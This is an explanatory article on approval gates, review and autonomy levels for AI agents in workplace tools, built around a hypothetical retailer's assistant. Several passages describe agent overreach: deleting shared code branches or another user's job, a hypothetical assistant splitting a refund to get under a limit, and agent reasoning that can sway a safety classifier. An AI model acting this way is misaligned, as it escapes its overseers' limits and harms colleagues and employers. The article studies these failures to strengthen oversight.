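# Human review, approval and opt-out mechanisms for AI outputs in workplace software

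## What it means to hand work to an AI and keep a say in it

Human review, approval and opt-out mechanisms let people keep some control over artificial intelligence in the software they use at work. Such software drafts emails and reports, writes program code and recommends decisions. Increasingly, it also takes actions, such as sending messages, changing files or making payments. The mechanisms include an edit box under a draft, a prompt that asks permission before a command runs, an off switch on a settings page, and a way for customers to reach a person.

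*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines AI agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions in an environment. Checking the text an agent produced is only part of reviewing its work, because some of what the agent did may not appear in the text.

### A retailer and its assistant

Suppose an online retailer of household goods has an AI assistant in its customer-service software. The assistant drafts replies to customers for an employee to send. It issues refunds of up to $50 on its own but needs an employee's consent for larger ones. Every Monday, it compiles a report on the past week's complaints for the managers of the warehouse and the delivery team.

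People can have a say in this work at four moments. Before it starts, someone chooses whether the assistant should handle a message at all. While it runs, an employee can allow or refuse a refund, or interrupt the assistant. Once a draft is finished, she can accept it, edit it or throw it away. After the reply has gone out, she can try to reverse a mistaken refund, and a customer whom the assistant turned down can ask for a fresh decision. These moments are poor substitutes for one another. An employee can fix a wrong sentence with a few keystrokes before sending, but has to apologize for it afterwards, and a stop button is little help when a payment goes through in two seconds.

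The choices also belong to different people, who want different things. The employee who uses the tool wants a short queue and no blame for errors she didn't make. The administrator who configures it sets the $50 limit, decides which buttons employees see and picks the *defaults*, the settings that apply when a person makes no choice. She wants one configuration that works for everybody. The employer pays for the software, answers for its results and watches the cost per message. The customer wants the right answer quickly. The assistant also affects colleagues who never use it, such as the warehouse manager whose team is blamed for broken plates in the Monday report. A rule that an employee must approve every refund protects the employer's money, but it takes the employee's time and makes the customer wait.

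### Delegation, review, approval, override and opt-out

*Delegation* means handing an AI system all or part of a task or decision before anyone knows the result. Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, distinguish it from *usage*, in which a worker applies the tool to a task after deciding to transfer it. Different people can do the delegating and the using. When an administrator turns on automatic drafting for a department, she delegates the drafting for every employee in it, and an employee who opens a message and finds a draft waiting is only using the assistant's work.

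Ulloa and colleagues surveyed 885 product managers at Microsoft and interviewed 15 of them. What the managers would delegate depended on whether a task felt like part of their professional role, who would answer for it, and personal and social matters such as stigma within the team. Team norms and company policy shaped all three. Microsoft sells AI tools and encourages its staff to use them, and only 17% of the managers invited took part, so results may differ at other workplaces. The study borrows a definition in which delegation transfers responsibility for outcomes along with the task, but its title quotes the view that accountability must stay with humans. The narrower definition avoids this conflict because it moves only execution to the AI and treats who answers for the outcome as a separate question.

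In *output review*, a person checks the AI's finished output and accepts, corrects or rejects it. Correcting or rejecting the output doesn't undo actions the AI took while producing it. Suppose an assistant pays a customer a $40 refund while drafting a reply that mentions the payment. The employee can delete the sentence about the refund, but that doesn't reverse the payment.

Programmers face the same gap, since an agent that writes code also runs commands and reads files. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers recruited through social media, referrals and a paid panel. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance.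 The answers are self-reported, the sample does not represent developers in general, and we can infer little about shop staff from the percentages. But an agent's actions have effects outside the product whether it handles refunds or writes code, so a person can review the product carefully without reviewing the actions closely.

*Approval* is consent to an action before it happens. It requires an *approval gate*, where the software holds a proposed action until someone allows or refuses it. The message asking the user to decide is a *permission prompt*. *Plan approval* is consent to an AI's outline of a whole task before it starts, and it covers the individual steps only loosely. For example, an employee who agrees to "settle this morning's late-parcel complaints" has not looked at any of the thirty refunds that follow. A rule under which refunds above $50 go through after ten minutes unless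 the employee objects is a veto, though a settings menu might well call it approval, because the software proceeds without an answer. If the employee is at lunch and never sees the refunds, they still go through and nominally count as allowed.

To *override* an AI is to replace its decision or recommendation with one's own. Rejecting its output is not enough. If an employee rejects an assistant's draft refusing a refund, for example, the assistant may write another refusal in kinder words. To override it, the employee must be able to grant the refund herself, either in the assistant's window or through the ordinary payment system. Software that offers only "approve" and "try again" lets her reject the draft but not override the decision.

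*Opt-out* can mean declining to use an AI feature, declining to let it process one's data, or declining to be served or judged by it. People tend to treat these as the same. An employee who can edit every draft but cannot switch the assistant off has review but no opt-out. A colleague who switches off the drafts may find that the assistant still reads her correspondence for a report. A customer who asks for a person may get one who pastes in the assistant's draft, so the assistant is still writing the reply. Some of these refusals are legal rights in some places, while others are available only as long as an administrator leaves the setting visible.

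### Levels of automation

Engineers worked on partial control long before language models existed. In 1951 Fitts published a list of what "men" do better and what "machines" do better, an approach that suits jobs given entirely to one or the other. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed the idea of levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles with mechanical arms and sensors. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the idea arose to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

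The version that most later writers cite is a ten-step summary in a paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. With a refund as the decision, the steps are these:

1. The computer gives no help, and the employee decides and pays.
2. It sets out all the options: full refund, part refund, replacement, voucher, nothing.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
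4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the employee approves.
6. It gives her a limited time to veto, then carries the suggestion out.
7. It acts, and always tells her afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells her only if she asks.
9. It acts, and tells her only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to her.

If the employee doesn't answer the request, the AI withholds the refund at step five but issues it at step six. From step seven upward, she can respond only after the AI has issued the refund, and the steps differ in whether she is told about it.

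Parasuraman and colleagues also gave the scale a second dimension. They split a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying the action out) and observed that a system can automate each to a different degree. This matters for approval. For a $70 refund, the assistant looks up the order, reads the customer's messages, writes a two-line summary and proposes to pay. The employee then approves or refuses, which is step five of the scale. But the assistant has already done the first two stages without her, so she judges its summary rather than the complaint itself. This fits Parasuraman and colleagues' warning that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. If the summary leaves out a message in which the customer accepted a replacement instead, the approval gate can work as designed and the refund will still be wrong. The employee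 is also subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Critics correctly objected that the levels give designers no guidance on which one to choose. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* replies that the levels in the original report were never meant for that use.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues based their scale for AI agents on the user's role rather than the machine's behaviour. They define *autonomy* as how far an agent's developers intend it to operate without the user's involvement. They treat this as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run alone on simple tasks.

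| User's role | Who plans | What the user can do | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | Call on the agent when wanted; approve anything it suggests before it acts | The employee writes the reply and asks for a softer opening line |
| 2. Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan and the work directly, divide up tasks, take over at any time | The assistant drafts, and the employee rewrites the second paragraph |
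| 3. Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | Comment, pause, request changes; perhaps no means of editing freely or taking over | The assistant handles a complaint and asks how generous to be |
| 4. Approver | The agent, which displays its plan for information only | Clear obstacles, supply passwords, sign off consequential actions | The assistant settles complaints and stops only for refunds above $50 |
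| 5. Observer | The agent | Read the activity log; use an emergency off-switch | The assistant compiles the Monday report |

The name "approver" can mislead because approval also occurs at the operator level, where the agent carries out none of its own suggestions until the user agrees. At the approver level, the agent asks the user about little beyond the actions that need approval. An approver can see the agent's plan but isn't asked to approve it, whereas a collaborator edits the plan and a consultant asks for changes to it.

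The other names are confusing too. An older scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out alongside this one, also uses "consultant" and "collaborator", but to describe the AI's role rather than the user's. On the older scale, a consultant is an AI that waits for a human to invoke it, while on this scale it is a user whose agent plans and works over long stretches by itself.

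*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a firm's own agents by risk, adopts the five roles and calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises. But the autonomy level alone is a limited guide to risk. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from *agency*, an agent's capacity to act, which depends on its tools. If the administrator lets the assistant cancel orders as well as refund them, its agency grows but the employee's role stays the same.

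### What the scales leave out

A level describes how one task runs, and one product usually involves several. The retailer's employee is a collaborator on replies, an approver on refunds and an observer of the Monday report, all in the same product. People also set the level themselves. When Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents across eleven activities, differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation and differences between activities for 2.1%. Neither explained the remaining 70.3%. Their pilot asked about the five roles, but participants found these slow and difficult to interpret, so the study used a plain scale from close supervision to independent work instead. A vendor's statement that its assistant is "a level four" may therefore describe how the product was built more than how any given person uses it.

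The decision to use AI at all gets little attention. Sheridan and Verplank's scale includes a step with no computer help, but doesn't address who chose it. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Weiss (2026) sorts collaboration by how independently the AI works and how often it takes the initiative, and states that his patterns begin after the decision to use it. These patterns also assume that the user has enough expertise to judge the output, which a new employee in her first week does not have.

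Checking after the fact is also missing. Weiss argues that delegating work frees a person's attention but reduces their oversight, so they should review at least a sample of the results. A manager who reads every tenth complaint behind the Monday report and one who forwards the report unread both count as observers. Approvals vary just as much in quality. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping among their open questions, and they point out that an agent that needs only a simple click to proceed carries risks similar to those of an agent that needs no approval. Approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after many similar prompts, makes rubber-stamping more likely.

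The framework's proposed test for autonomy does not settle the matter either. A tester would run an agent on a set of tasks without help, then add user involvement round by round until the agent passed a threshold. The least involvement it needed to pass would determine its level. An agent that stops because its developers told it to ask could get the same level as one that stops because it is stuck, although the framework depends on distinguishing design from capability.

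Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, whether human or AI. If a sorting program passes messages to the retailer's assistant, the sorting program is the user, so the "approver" of a refund may not be a person. The user of the Monday report is whoever scheduled it, who may have since left the company. The warehouse manager has no role on the scale, though the report is about his team. A customer whose complaint reached the assistant through an employee has no role either, and whether she can contest the decision depends on arrangements that neither scale describes.

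## Approving an action before it happens

Many so-called approval gates don't block any action. *Azure Human Approvals* (Bertram, 2026) describes three teams that all claim to require human approval. One posts a card with buttons in a chat channel, but no process is waiting for the answer. Another relies on a yes-or-no field that the calling program fills in itself. The third team's agent stops before it acts and resumes only when an identified person decides. Bertram counts only the third as a gate, because the other two agents can act without anyone's decision.

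Several workplace products now have approval gates. Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork, which is generally available for work accounts, is an agent that sends emails, schedules meetings and edits files for office workers. Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for companies that build their own agents. GitHub Copilot CLI is a command-line coding agent for programmers, and Creatio sells customer-relationship software with agents that can stop for approval. Most of the details below come from the makers' own documentation, which is good evidence of how they designed the gates but not of how many mistakes the gates stop.

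### From trigger to log

Microsoft decides which actions Cowork should pause on for approval, but two of its documents list different actions. The product's *Application card* lists sending emails, posting messages, scheduling meetings and modifying files as sensitive actions. *Explore how Cowork works*, a Microsoft training unit, omits modifying files, adds sharing documents, and says such actions "typically" pause. A user who asks Cowork to tidy a shared spreadsheet can't be sure from these lists whether it will pause for approval before changing it.

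Microsoft (2025) introduced a preview feature in Copilot Studio that lets the person building an agent have a workflow send an approval request to a named colleague at a fixed point. Microsoft (2026) then announced a switch for individual tools that pauses every call to the tool for approval, whatever the agent's instructions are. This is stricter than writing "ask before paying" in the instructions, because the model then has to judge when the instruction applies. Microsoft planned the general release for September 2026, but its roadmap entry of 1 September still listed the switch as "in development", so it is best treated as a planned feature.

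A related feature did reach customers in preview at the end of that month. Gomez (2026), in *Copilot Studio*, explains that *hooks* run a company's own workflow before each tool call, and that the workflow can block the call. In his example, a hook blocks any email to an address outside the company. The retailer could use one to block refunds above $500 without involving an employee.

Once the rule applies, the agent has to stop, possibly for days. Keeping its program running would be wasteful, and a server restart could lose the work. Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* describes a developer framework in which the run ends when the agent returns a request for input instead of a final answer. The application then starts a new run with the person's reply. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a saved workflow that can wait for months without a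 running agent. Some of Cloudflare's agents act by writing a short program and running it. When the program reaches an action that needs approval, the system records the action with its details and halts. After approval, it runs the same program again from the top but takes the results of completed steps from a log, so that approving the second refund on a list doesn't pay the first one twice.

The facts can also change while an action is waiting for approval. Suppose the assistant proposes a $70 refund for a cracked lamp on Monday, a colleague sends a replacement on Tuesday, and an employee approves the refund on Thursday. The proposal is out of date by then, so the software should check the order again before it issues the refund.

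An employee needs to see what she is approving. Cowork's dialog shows the full text of an email and labels medium-risk and high-risk actions. In Visual Studio Code's *Your first agent session*, the code editor displays the exact command that the agent wants to run. The approval card in NinjaCat's *Human-in-the-Loop (v1)* instead gives a plain-language summary. Shop staff can read a summary more easily than a command, but it may describe the action wrongly, while the exact details are what the software will execute. Libnanews' *AI agents at work* argues that a confirmation is more useful if it shows the precise address, everyone copied in and the attached file.

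Even an exact preview, such as "$70 to the card ending 4412", doesn't show whether the customer should get the money. A developer's mistake can also make the preview wrong. Cloudflare advises showing every detail of an action, but its sample code for a list of pending expense claims sets each amount to zero as a placeholder. A developer who copied the code without filling in the real amount would put "$0" at the top of every request.

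The choices are fairly uniform. In Cowork, a user can allow the action once, allow it and skip the prompt for similar actions, or cancel. The announced Copilot Studio switch lets the user approve the action, approve it for the session, or deny it. Altostrat's *Human in the loop* adds a fourth option, editing the details before approving. An employee who thinks the $70 for the lamp should be halved could then change it to $35 and approve. Without an edit option, she has to refuse and hope that the assistant's next proposal is closer to what she wants.

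When a user refuses an action, Cowork skips it and continues with the rest of the request, NinjaCat hands the conversation back to the user, and Creatio ends the agent's turn. Continuing works well for unrelated tasks but is risky when later steps depend on the refused one. For example, an assistant that skips a refund could still send the reply telling the customer that the money is on its way.

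The software therefore has to tell the model about the refusal. Microsoft's developer framework records in the conversation that a person rejected the tool, and the model receives that record when it continues, according to *Human-in-the-loop with function approvals in Microsoft Agent Framework*. Including a reason is more useful still. When the hook in Gomez's example blocks an outside email, its message tells the model to offer a draft that the user can send herself. But explaining a limit doesn't enforce it. An assistant told that a $70 refund is too much might propose two refunds of $35, both under the retailer's $50 limit, so the limit should apply to the total refunded on an order.

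Approval systems also need a rule for requests that no one answers. In Cloudflare's examples, the software sends a reminder after four hours, escalates the request to a manager after 24, and times out after seven days. (Visual Studio Magazine's *Copilot Studio Adds Near Real Time Security Controls for AI Agents* (2025) reports that an automated monitor connected to Copilot Studio has one second to respond.) NinjaCat marks paused scheduled runs as awaiting approval, and Cowork users can filter their tasks for those that need input. If no one answers a request in these designs, the action isn't taken.

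Copilot Studio's hooks *fail open*, so if the workflow crashes, times out or returns something unreadable, the agent goes ahead with the action as though the hook had returned nothing. Gomez thinks this is the right default for a conversational product, but he passes on Microsoft's advice not to make a hook the only safeguard for a critical rule. GitHub made the safer choice for a mode in which an AI model approves clearly safe actions and leaves the rest to the user. Thomas reports in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement* that if this mode is unavailable, the tool goes back to asking the user about every action.

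Finally, the approval gate should keep a record of each request. The approval history in Permit.io's guide *Human in the loop* shows who decided, how long they took, and whether the request ended in approval, rejection, a timeout or cancellation. The time taken is worth recording because it would reveal an employee who approved forty refunds in two seconds each. Cloudflare's sample database allows only "approved" and "rejected", so a request that nobody answered would have no recorded decision. Its sample approval button also reports every approver as "admin" until the developer replaces the word with a real identity. Approval doesn't prove that the action worked. Libnanews points out that someone has to check the mail system to know whether an email went out. For a refund, they would check the payment system.

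### Steps or plans, one person or two

Cowork uses step approval. It breaks a request into steps and starts working without asking the user to approve the plan. Under plan approval, the retailer's employee would first see an outline such as "refund everyone whose parcel is more than a week late". She could object to the policy, perhaps because the firm sends vouchers instead. But the assistant may not yet have found the customers or worked out the amounts, so she can't catch a refund to the wrong person. Step approval shows her each customer and amount, but she may miss a problem with the policy because every refund can look reasonable on its own. A long task with expensive steps may need both kinds of approval.

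Answering thirty prompts one by one is tedious, so some products group them. Permit.io's approvers can select several requests and approve or reject them together, with keyboard shortcuts. Kitemesh's *Tool approval* describes a stricter kind of batch, which the user must approve or deny as a whole. This suits actions that belong together, such as cancelling an order and refunding it, but works badly for unrelated refunds. If each refund independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, a batch of thirty has a 45% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.98³⁰). An employee who spots a mistake must then let it through or hold up the entire batch.

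The person who decides which actions need approval often isn't the one who approves them. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* lets administrators of the software-development platform set each tool to "Always Allow", "Always Ask" or "Always Deny". The rules depend on the user's role and on whether the tool reads, writes or deletes. These categories are simple to administer, but they don't reflect the size of an action. At the retailer, a $5 voucher and a $5,000 refund would both count as writing. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, written for an agent that helps engineers run cloud services, allows an on-call engineer to have a temporary permission in one conversation without changing the rules for other conversations.

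Limits set in advance matter more for agents that work when nobody is there to approve their actions. In November 2026 Microsoft released Autopilot, an agent that runs round the clock, to selected business customers. According to Mint's *Microsoft launches ‘Autopilot’ AI agent, pitches human control to win enterprise trust*, its main selling point is that managers set the limits on what it can do. So far this is Microsoft's description, and its evidence comes from internal use.

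Creatio lets a company choose between "self-confirmation", in which the person using the agent answers the prompt, and "delegated approval", which sends the request to someone else. Contact centres already use delegated approval for human staff. In NICE's *Handle Approval Requests in Agent Workspace for Microsoft Teams*, the "agent" is an employee, and a colleague approves her message to a customer or sends it back with a reason. A second person can stop an employee who is careless or who is refunding her friends. But adding a reviewer costs more, and the reviewer knows less about the case and keeps the customer waiting until he is free.

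When two people are involved, the software has to establish who they are. Cloudflare's example for several approvers rejects a second approval from the same user. The security company Hypr goes further in its AgentPass product, where a supervisor authorises sensitive actions with a passkey (a cryptographic login credential), according to Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows*. A passkey is good evidence of who approved an action such as a refund, but it doesn't show that the supervisor read the request.

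The broadest approval option stops further prompts. Microsoft's documents call Cowork's version both "Always allow" and "Don't ask again", although it lasts only for the current conversation. It covers what Microsoft calls "similar actions". If any two emails count as similar, a user who allows a note to a colleague has also allowed later emails to customers. The application card claims that the approval system ensures explicit consent before anything irreversible happens, but after a user chooses "Don't ask again", that consent covers emails Cowork hasn't written yet.

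Coding tools can extend consent further, so that a programmer who has reviewed one command also approves later ones. GitHub's *Allowing tools* describes options to allow a tool once or for the session, and some options save the permission so that the prompt doesn't return. GitHub notes that a shell command, a typed instruction to the computer, can do anything the user's account can do, including deleting files.

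### When a gate is worth its cost

Approval gates slow work down even when the reviewer is good at the job. When GitHub's coding agent changes a program, a person must by default approve the automated workflows that test the change, because these may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges that waiting for approval delays the test results, and describes a setting that lets administrators skip the approval step. GitHub gives no figures for the delay or the risk, but a short calculation shows which figures an administrator would need.

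Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, and L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead. Without a gate, the average loss per action is p × L. With a gate, the reviewer stops a share d of the wrong actions, the detection rate, and so saves p × d × L on average. Each interruption costs c, whether or not the action was wrong. The gate is therefore worth having if

p × d × L > c.

In a hypothetical example, an assistant wrongly issues 2% of refunds (p = 0.02), and each wrong refund loses $200. Without an approval gate, the average loss is $4 per refund. Reviewing a refund takes an employee two minutes, which costs $1 at $30 an hour. The gate therefore saves money only if the employee catches more than a quarter of the wrong refunds (d × $4 > $1, so d > 0.25).

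The same figures suggest that the retailer's $50 limit is too low. If 2% of refunds are wrong, the average loss on a $50 refund is 0.02 × $50 = $1, so an employee who caught every mistake would save only as much as her review costs. If she catches half, the limit should be $100. This assumes that the assistant is wrong equally often on small and large refunds, which the retailer would have to check. Customers may also learn the limit and ask for slightly less.

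So far the calculation treats refusals as free when they are mistaken. Let f be the share of good actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses, and G the cost of each such refusal, such as a second round of emails with an annoyed customer. The condition becomes

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × G.

If the employee wrongly refuses 2% of good refunds and each mistake costs $30, this adds about $0.59 per refund, and she has to catch 40% of the wrong refunds to break even, up from 25%. A high detection rate isn't enough by itself. Someone who refused half of all refunds by tossing a coin would catch half of the wrong ones, but he would save $2 per refund and cost $15.70, nearly all of it from refusing refunds that customers should have received.

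Plan approval compares well in this calculation because its cost doesn't grow with every step. Thirty refunds of $200 carry an average total loss of $120, and approving each one separately costs $30. Reading the plan costs $3 if it takes six minutes, so it pays for itself if it prevents 2.5% of the loss. The employee can't spot a wrong customer in the plan, but noticing a wrong policy now and then is enough to cover the cost.

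"Don't ask again" saves c on every later action but lowers the detection rate to zero. It is the right choice only for a class of actions where the gate wasn't worth having in the first place. The interruption takes the employee's time, while most of the loss from a wrong refund falls on her employer. She therefore has a reason to switch off prompts that the employer would want to keep, which is a good argument for letting administrators limit the option. GitHub's business customers, for example, can forbid the "Allow All" setting.

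### Mistakes that can and can't be undone

L is the loss that remains after any attempt to correct the mistake, so it is smaller when the mistake is reversible. Suppose the retailer recovers three in four mistaken refunds, at a cost of $10 each in staff time. The average loss from a mistaken refund falls from $200 to $57.50, made up of $50 in unrecovered money and $7.50 in staff time. The employee would then have to catch 87% of mistakes to justify the $1 interruption, even before counting wrongful refusals.

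The retailer lets its assistant delete old order files, an action that is rarely wrong but permanent. One deletion in 2,000 mistakenly destroys a day's live orders and costs $20,000. The table compares this with the refund, again with invented figures and c = $1.

| Action | Chance of error (p) | Loss per error (L) | Average loss per action | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund, money gone for good | 0.02 | $200 | $4.00 | above 0.25 |
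| Refund, three in four recovered | 0.02 | $57.50 | $1.15 | above 0.87 |
| Deletion, permanent | 0.0005 | $20,000 | $10.00 | above 0.10 |
| Deletion, files restorable for 30 days | 0.0005 | $100 | $0.05 | no gate pays |

Requiring approval for permanent deletions is easier to justify than requiring it for refunds, even though the assistant is forty times less likely to get a deletion wrong. Approval for deletions is worthwhile if the reviewer catches at least one mistake in ten. Keeping deleted files for 30 days is better still, provided somebody notices the mistake in time, because it interrupts nobody and limits the loss to the cost of restoring the files. The retailer should do that before it adds an approval prompt.

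Where no such safeguard is possible, the calculation is less dependable, because an error rate as low as one in 2,000 is hard to measure. If the assistant has made 1,000 deletions without a mistake, the firm can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three in 1,000. To show that even a perfect reviewer wouldn't be worth $1 per deletion, the firm would have to establish that the rate is below one in 20,000, which would take about 60,000 deletions without a mistake. A good record over a few months is therefore weak grounds for removing the approval step.

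The detection rate is also uncertain. An employee who sees 1,999 correct deletions for every wrong one may stop checking them, and the approval step could then fail even if it needs to catch only one mistake in ten.

An average also suits losses that a firm can absorb many times over. The retailer can treat a wrong $200 refund as a running cost because profits from good months cover it. If a single deletion could close the business, there might be no later profits to cover the loss, so a gate may be worth having even when it isn't worthwhile on average. The retailer might do better to remove the assistant's access to the deletion tool than to rely on a tired employee to make the right decision.

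## When the AI itself stops to ask

An approval gate stops only the kinds of action that someone listed in advance. Suppose a customer of the retailer writes, "The blue lamp arrived broken, please refund it", and her order contains two blue lamps, one for $30 and one for $45. Both prices are below the $50 limit, so no gate will hold the refund. An assistant that notices the ambiguity can ask her which lamp she means.

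The assistant pauses only if the model detects the ambiguity. If it overlooks the second lamp, it refunds whichever one it found first, whereas the gate holds a $70 refund regardless of the model's confidence. Someone also has to be there to answer. Unattended programs such as scheduled jobs "have no one to ask", according to lecture slides from UT Austin. If the assistant compiles the Monday report at five in the morning and can't determine whether an exchanged lamp counts as a complaint, it has to guess, leave the entry open or delay the report.

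### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how it wants its models to behave, sets out when they should pause. The current version dates from 29 October 2026 and replaced one of 18 August, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the rewrite was needed because, as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

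As the blogger thezvi summarises the new text in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model should check with the user if it expects that she wouldn't endorse her own request on reflection, or if an opportunity has come up that she may want to take. If an instruction is unclear, the model should ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It may not decide for itself what she really wants, because its forecast of her choice isn't "a decision the user has already made". So if the retailer's employee dictates an angry reply to a rude customer, the assistant can suggest that she reread it, but should send it if she still wants to.

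The AI should also avoid asking unnecessarily. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports an example in which a user has told ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate lava cake, the model should ask once and place the order if he confirms, but it shouldn't ask at all if he wants cupcakes for his child's class. A fixed rule requiring approval for sweets would have interrupted both orders.

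The Spec is stricter about the limits of a task. Before booking a business trip to London, for example, the model should propose exact terms, with a budget of at most $4,000 and 24 hours to finish. It must then stay within those terms even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests. The model would have to ask again before making a $4,050 booking, even one with a much better flight.

OpenAI also tells its models to control and communicate side effects, the changes an agent causes beyond the task itself. Users couldn't waive this rule until October, but now they can if they do so explicitly, a change thezvi regrets. An employee in a hurry at the retailer could tell the assistant not to worry about side effects, but she couldn't waive a gate that the administrator had locked.

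His main criticism of the new version is that many of its examples have such obvious answers that they teach little about difficult cases. One of the examples in Clubic supports this. ChatGPT has permission to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, but must stop if the bank details change, as any bookkeeper would. It is harder to say what ChatGPT should do if the bank details stay the same but the usual $900 invoice has risen to $4,800.

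Anthropic has written a constitution for its Claude models. thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. An administrator can test a specific rule more easily than a virtue. For example, she can change a supplier's bank details in a trial run and see whether the agent stops. She would have to run that test with OpenAI's models too, because CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI has said its models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec.

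### The price of a question

A question interrupts the person, and a wrong guess can mean redoing the work. The calculation for approval gates applies here, except that the assistant has to estimate its own chance of being wrong. Suppose an employee asks for a report on "last month's breakages", which could mean the calendar month or the past 30 days. Answering a question costs $1 of her time, and redoing the report costs $5. If her answer would settle the matter, the assistant should ask only when its chance of guessing wrong is above 20% ($1 ÷ $5). If it is choosing which of two customers called Ana Silva should get a $200 refund, and the retailer can't recover the money from the wrong one, it should ask when that chance is above 0.5% ($1 ÷ $200).

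An overconfident model skips questions it should ask. If it estimates a 0.1% chance of paying the wrong Ana Silva when the true chance is 3%, it won't ask, which saves $1 but loses $6 on average. When the assistant doesn't ask, the employee can't tell whether its estimate is accurate or overconfident.

Often the assistant can save the user time by stating a guess instead of asking. Infobae describes an example from the Spec in which the model can compare job offers using a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, provided that it shows this assumption and lets her correct it. The breakages report could open with "Covers 1–30 September", and an employee who wanted something else would see the mistake at once. This works for drafts and reports because nothing has happened yet when she reads them, but it doesn't work for a payment. For payments, the assistant can reduce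 interruptions by agreeing all the terms at the start, as with the London trip, although it can't ask in advance about facts it discovers on the way.

### What "clean up the old files" permits

The 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), since replaced, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The user probably wanted the files sorted. Someone who agrees to a goal agrees only to the methods they had in mind or could reasonably expect. The more damage a method does and the harder it is to undo, the less likely it is that a short, general request covered it.

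Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar cases, adapted from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on his own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. In that case, even a precise instruction might not have been enough, because a user can't consent on a colleague's behalf.

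Anthropic now has a second AI model, a classifier, check the agent's riskier actions. Anthropic instructs it to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Applying this rule to every step would make delegation pointless, because the user would have to name each file. Anthropic therefore lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, since users can review those changes in the project's version history. The retailer could similarly read "clean up the old order files" as permission to move them to an archive, since anyone can move them back, but not to delete them permanently.

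Even an emphatic instruction doesn't authorize an agent to do whatever would work. In another example from the Spec, reported by Clubic, a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers, but ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family. It should tell the user that it failed and ask whether they will pay the fee.

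Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the company's employees wanted. The classifier let through about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the code's history, or treated one earlier approval as covering a similar action later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth the trade-off.

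With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. Anthropic measured these rates on its own product and its own programmers, so a retailer shouldn't expect the same percentages. But shop staff also give vague instructions, so the same difficulty will arise when a model reads them.

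### Honest requests and real refusals

An assistant that asks "Tidy the order folder?" will probably get a yes, but the employee won't know what she has agreed to. An honest request states what will change, whom it affects and whether anyone can undo it: "Permanently delete 412 order files from 2019? The warehouse team also uses this folder. Nobody can restore the files." If the assistant knows that three of the files concern open disputes, it should include that too. Calling the deletion "routine maintenance" would be dishonest even if every number was right.

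thezvi reproduces an example from the Spec of when a model should stop to ask. A user asks for chicken pad thai from any nearby restaurant, and the model has seen a peanut allergy mentioned in an old order confirmation. Before ordering, it should tell the user what it noticed and where, and ask whether to add a note for the restaurant. The Spec treats adding the note silently as a mistake, because the model would pass on private information that the user hadn't chosen to share. Ignoring the allergy is a more dangerous mistake. thezvi agrees with the principle but points out that the dish is an odd choice, since pad thai normally comes with peanuts.

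An agent's own reasons for an action can mislead whoever is judging it. Anthropic hides these reasons from the classifier that judges Claude's actions, so that Claude can't persuade it with claims such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". The classifier performed worse on the overreach cases when it could read the agent's messages and the results of its actions. Anthropic suspects that a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more room to influence the decision. The test involved a model rather than people, but an employee who reads the assistant's case for a refund before its details could be swayed in the same way, so it would be sensible to put the details first.

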